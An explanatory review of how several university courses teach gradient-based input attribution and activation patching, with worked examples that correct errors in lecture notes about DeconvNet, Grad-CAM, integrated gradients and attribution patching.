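Molnar's formula and numbers for DeconvNet are right, but his verbal description fits the vanilla gradient instead. At a ReLU, DeconvNet blocks only negative backward signals, regardless of the forward activation. In his own example, the signal of 1.1 therefore passes through a unit whose forward activation was zero. Molnar mistakenly writes that DeconvNet records which activations the forward pass set to zero and sets them to zero again in the backward pass. What it does store from the forward pass is the location of the maximum in each pooling layer.

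He makes a similar slip with the vanilla gradient, writing that a ReLU lets the signal through where the activation is "positive or zero", but his formula and example block it at zero.

Molnar's account of saturation leaves out a step. The network of Shrikumar and colleagues computes h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and then y = 1 − h. Molnar says the ReLU's activation equals the sum of the two inputs while that sum is below 1, and stays at 1 after that, but this describes y rather than h. He is right that the gradient is zero in the saturated region.

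Pastor works through a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and correctly shows that gradient × input gives 0 at x = 2 even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. A later slide has the function wrong, as 1 − ReLU(x), which would be −1 at x = 2, but the calculation below it uses the right function and gets the correct integrated gradients score of about 1.

The three accounts of Grad-CAM also differ from the original:

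- Molnar's formula averages the gradient over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does. But his recipe in words weights each position of the map by its own gradient, which is HiResCAM and can move the brightest spot.
- Bau's formula has no ReLU, so the map keeps its negative values. This preserves evidence against the class, but a student who compares the result with a standard library's output will see a different picture.
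- Molnar classes Grad-CAM with the plain gradient, as a method that shows whether changing a pixel would change the prediction. Pastor likewise describes the positive regions as pixels whose intensity should increase. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, so its map is closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity.

In discussing tests of saliency maps, Molnar reports that a constant shift of the input leaves the gradient unchanged, but then lists vanilla gradients among the methods whose explanations changed. These claims contradict each other because the vanilla gradient map is the gradient. Kindermans and colleagues found that the map stayed the same.

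Bau's summary of the randomisation tests is too broad. He writes that scrambling the top layer barely changes the maps from gradient-based methods, with Grad-CAM as the exception. In the original paper, the plain gradient's map changes too, and the result for gradient × input and integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Sankaran explains the effect of signs accurately and gives the most careful summary of the tests in these texts.

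### The linear-model exercise

Sankaran asks students whether this statement is true or false: integrated gradients and the plain gradient give the same saliency map for a linear model f(x) = wᵀx. The notes print no answer. The statement is true under Sankaran's formula, which leaves out the change from the baseline, so that both maps equal w. It is false under the original definition, which gives pixel i a score of wᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1 show how much the multiplication matters:

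| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Gradient | IG, black baseline (0) | IG, grey baseline (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.85 |

Pixel 1 has the largest gradient in absolute value, but integrated gradients with a black baseline ranks it last because the pixel is almost black and so differs little from the baseline. The scores for the black baseline add up to the output, f(x) = −0.1. The scores for the grey baseline add up to −0.85, the difference between −0.1 and the grey image's output of 0.75. The sum of the gradients doesn't correspond to a difference between two outputs.

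If every pixel differs from its baseline by the same amount, as in a uniform white image with a black baseline, the scores are proportional to the weights, so the two heatmaps look the same after rescaling.

A student who tests the statement with Captum, the library in Sankaran's own code example, will find it false, because Captum multiplies by the change from the baseline unless the user switches this off. In that example, Sankaran computes both maps for a photograph of a cockatoo, finds that integrated gradients shows the bird more clearly, and infers that the gradients must be saturating. But the bird could be clearer only because the multiplication puts the photograph's pixel values into the scores. For the same reason, integrated gradients would show more of the picture than the gradient map even for a linear model, which never saturates.

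The randomisation test in the same example supports this reading. Sankaran scrambles the network in five stages and measures the rank correlation between the original map and each new one. The correlation falls to 0.55 after the first stage, which he describes as a drop, then stays between 0.50 and 0.53, ending at 0.51. Two unrelated maps would have a correlation near zero. His code takes absolute values before comparing the maps, so the brightness of the image probably accounts for much of the remaining correlation. The code also leaves the final classification layer intact, whereas the original test scrambles that layer first.

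### Patching before gradients

Northeastern University (2026) taught a course called Neural Mechanics in which students meet patching before input attribution. The order was:

1. Week 5: causal localisation, which includes activation patching.
2. Week 6: probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's activations.
3. Week 7: input attribution, with the integrated gradients paper as a reading.
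4. Week 8: circuits, with papers on the IOI circuit, ACDC and EAP-IG.

This order helps because students have already run the experiment whose result a gradient later estimates. Northeastern University's *Week 5* also includes attribution methods among the techniques of the causal week.

The course page on attribution, *Week 7*, again separates the two subjects, defining attribution as finding which input tokens mattered and leaving internal components to circuit analysis. It suggests that students combine them by finding the important tokens, looking for heads that attend to those tokens, and testing these heads by patching. In one line on saturation, it also recommends EAP-GP, a relative of EAP-IG whose path avoids saturated regions.

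In a class exercise from Northeastern University's *Week 8*, students look for the parts of a model that recognise puns. They collect what they know from earlier weeks, including which tokens had the highest attribution, and write down a hypothesis. They then spend 25 minutes running EAP-IG to score the attention heads, and 20 minutes patching the five best heads to see how much of the effect they account for. The page explains path patching and ACDC step by step but leaves the formula for EAP-IG to the assigned paper, so students have to notice for themselves that EAP-IG applies the previous week's integral to the model's connections.

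Some of the advice in *Week 7* needs correcting:

- It lists gradient × input as a remedy for saturation, after stating that saturation still affects the method. The earlier statement is right, because a gradient of zero times any input is zero.
- It calls ablation, which removes one token at a time, the ground truth. But ablation also gives two inputs a score of zero if either one is enough on its own.
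- It reports that integrated gradients passes the randomisation tests, without the qualification about signs.
- In its code example for Inseq, a library that computes attributions for text generation, a comment explains the setting n_steps=5 as the number of tokens to generate. For integrated gradients, this setting is the number of points on the path, and five is usually too few.

Sarti's (2026) lecture for that week connects inputs and components more directly than the course page does. He starts from two sources of a prediction, the text in the prompt and the weights learned in training, and pairs the first with input attribution and the second with component attribution.

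His example of contrastive attribution also helps explain why patching uses a logit difference. A model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The gradient of that word's probability gives "from" the highest score and "dog" almost none, because "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing". The gradient of the difference between the probabilities of "barking" and "crying" instead gives "dog" a high score and "from" a low one, because "from" fits both words equally well. The logit difference in IOI likewise removes whatever raises the logits of both names equally.

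Sarti and his colleagues applied such a contrastive gradient to every internal position of a model, using one forward and one backward pass. The result was coarser than real patching, but it still picked out the last token of the subject in a factual prompt.

He then introduces attribution patching as a similar idea that contrasts two inputs, and describes the score as the difference between the gradients of the two runs. This is wrong. As Nanda defines it, the method is a linear approximation to activation patching, so the score is the difference between the activations times one gradient. The toy model M = 3a₁ + a₁a₂, with clean values (1, 2) and corrupted values (0, 1), shows the difference:

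| Activation | Clean gradient | Corrupted gradient | Difference of gradients | Attribution patching | Real patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The difference of gradients gives both activations the same score, although patching a₁ has five times the effect. In a linear model, the difference would be zero for every activation.

Sarti's recommendation for student projects also differs from the assigned reading. He prefers LRP and GIM to integrated gradients because they change the backward pass and don't need many points on a path. He says variants that route the path through real words work but are not much better, whereas *Week 7* rates one of them, uniform discretized integrated gradients, as the best method for text.

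### Gradients before patching

Hanna, in *NLP1*, a lecture at the University of Amsterdam from 2025, moves in the other direction and makes the link between the two uses of gradients explicit. To explain attribution, he uses an example in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The lecture defines importance as a causal question at each level:

1. Change a token and see whether the prediction changes. Replacing "32" with "01" lowers the probability of "35" from 0.40 to 0.05.
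2. Because this takes too many runs for every token, estimate the effects instead.
3. Replace a component's output with its value from another prompt, which is activation patching.
4. Because each such patch takes a forward pass, "once more use gradient based attribution" to estimate the effect, which is attribution patching.

The words "once more" are the most direct statement in any of these courses that steps 2 and 4 are the same approximation. Later in the lecture, Hanna uses integrated gradients over learned features to study sentences that are easy to misparse, such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The method finds 65 influential features for one type of sentence and 155 for another. Hanna then tests the features by switching them on and off, so students also see that features found with gradients need checking.

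Hanna lists "causal guarantees of importance" as an advantage of component attribution, which could mislead. Real patches provide such a guarantee for the intervention they perform, but the gradient estimates from step 4 do not.

Stanford also starts with inputs in its interpretability course CS221M, which ran for the first time in spring 2026. Input attribution comes in week 2, general causal methods in week 3, causal mediation in week 4, and automated causal methods in week 5. The schedule does not list attribution patching, although Huang (2026), in *Behavioral Analysis and Input Attribution*, provides everything needed to explain it. Huang first teaches minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one feature. She then introduces the gradient as an implicit comparison of such a pair:

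slope ≈ (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

Multiplying both sides by x₁ − x₂ gives an estimate of y₁ − y₂, the change in output. If x is an activation and its two values come from a clean and a corrupted prompt, this is attribution patching.

Her slides also don't clearly separate sensitivity from contribution. Their stated goal is to find how much each feature contributes, but under the heading of gradient × input she interprets a linear model by the size of its weights. As the exercise above shows, the weights and the weight × input products can rank features in opposite orders.

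An earlier Stanford lecture, Huang's *Model Analysis and Interpretability* (2025), covers probing first, then attribution, then causal intervention. Zhong's *Lecture 11* (2026) combines causal tracing and attribution in one session of a course on the science of language models. Krishna and Kamath's computer vision lecture, *Interpretability* (2026), separates the methods more, calling pixel-level methods "traditional" and probing and counterfactuals "modern". That division fits the history of the field, but it doesn't show that current circuit methods use the same formula as the traditional ones.

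### Two exercises that could join the subjects

*Activation Patching*, a homework assignment from another Northeastern course, nearly links heatmaps and patching in a single network. Students take a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits and ask which of the 64 feature maps in its last layer matters most for telling 7s from 1s. They run the network on two images, copy one feature map from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes.

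These are the same kind of feature maps that Grad-CAM weights, so students could estimate the effect of patching each one with a single backward pass. For each map, they could multiply the change in activation by the gradient, sum the products over all positions, and compare the total with the measured effect of the patch they have already run. If only one linear layer follows the feature maps, the estimate for each class score is exact.

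ARENA, a programme of coding exercises for people who want to work on AI safety, teaches gradients through circuit analysis. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, its exercises include one on indirect object identification (IOI). In its newer exercises on attribution graphs, students write their own code to record activations, run the backward passes that give the gradient from one feature to another, and prune the graph. They then use the circuit-tracer library. Students are advised to build a transformer from scratch first and, for some exercises, to take an introduction to mechanistic interpretability. They can therefore learn to compute gradient × input for features without having seen a saliency map or the tests that exposed the weaknesses of such maps.

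Material can pass easily between the two subjects. Sarti, for example, explains integrated gradients scores for input tokens with a picture from Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that argues for using the method to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact.

### Evidence on learning outcomes

These materials don't show which order works better. Northeastern invites Neural Mechanics students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but the course page gives no results. Stanford's CS221M has no homework and bases 25% of the grade on participation and 75% on a final project, so it produces no test scores that could show whether students confuse sensitivity with contribution. Sankaran's notes include questions that could test this, but no data on students' answers.

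Teaching patching first plausibly helps students, because it gives them a measured effect to judge the gradient against. Hanna's order instead shows them the same approximation twice, so they can recognise it. A fair comparison would teach each order to one of two similar groups, then ask both groups to predict what the gradient, integrated gradients and a real patch will each show for a saturated network or a linear model.
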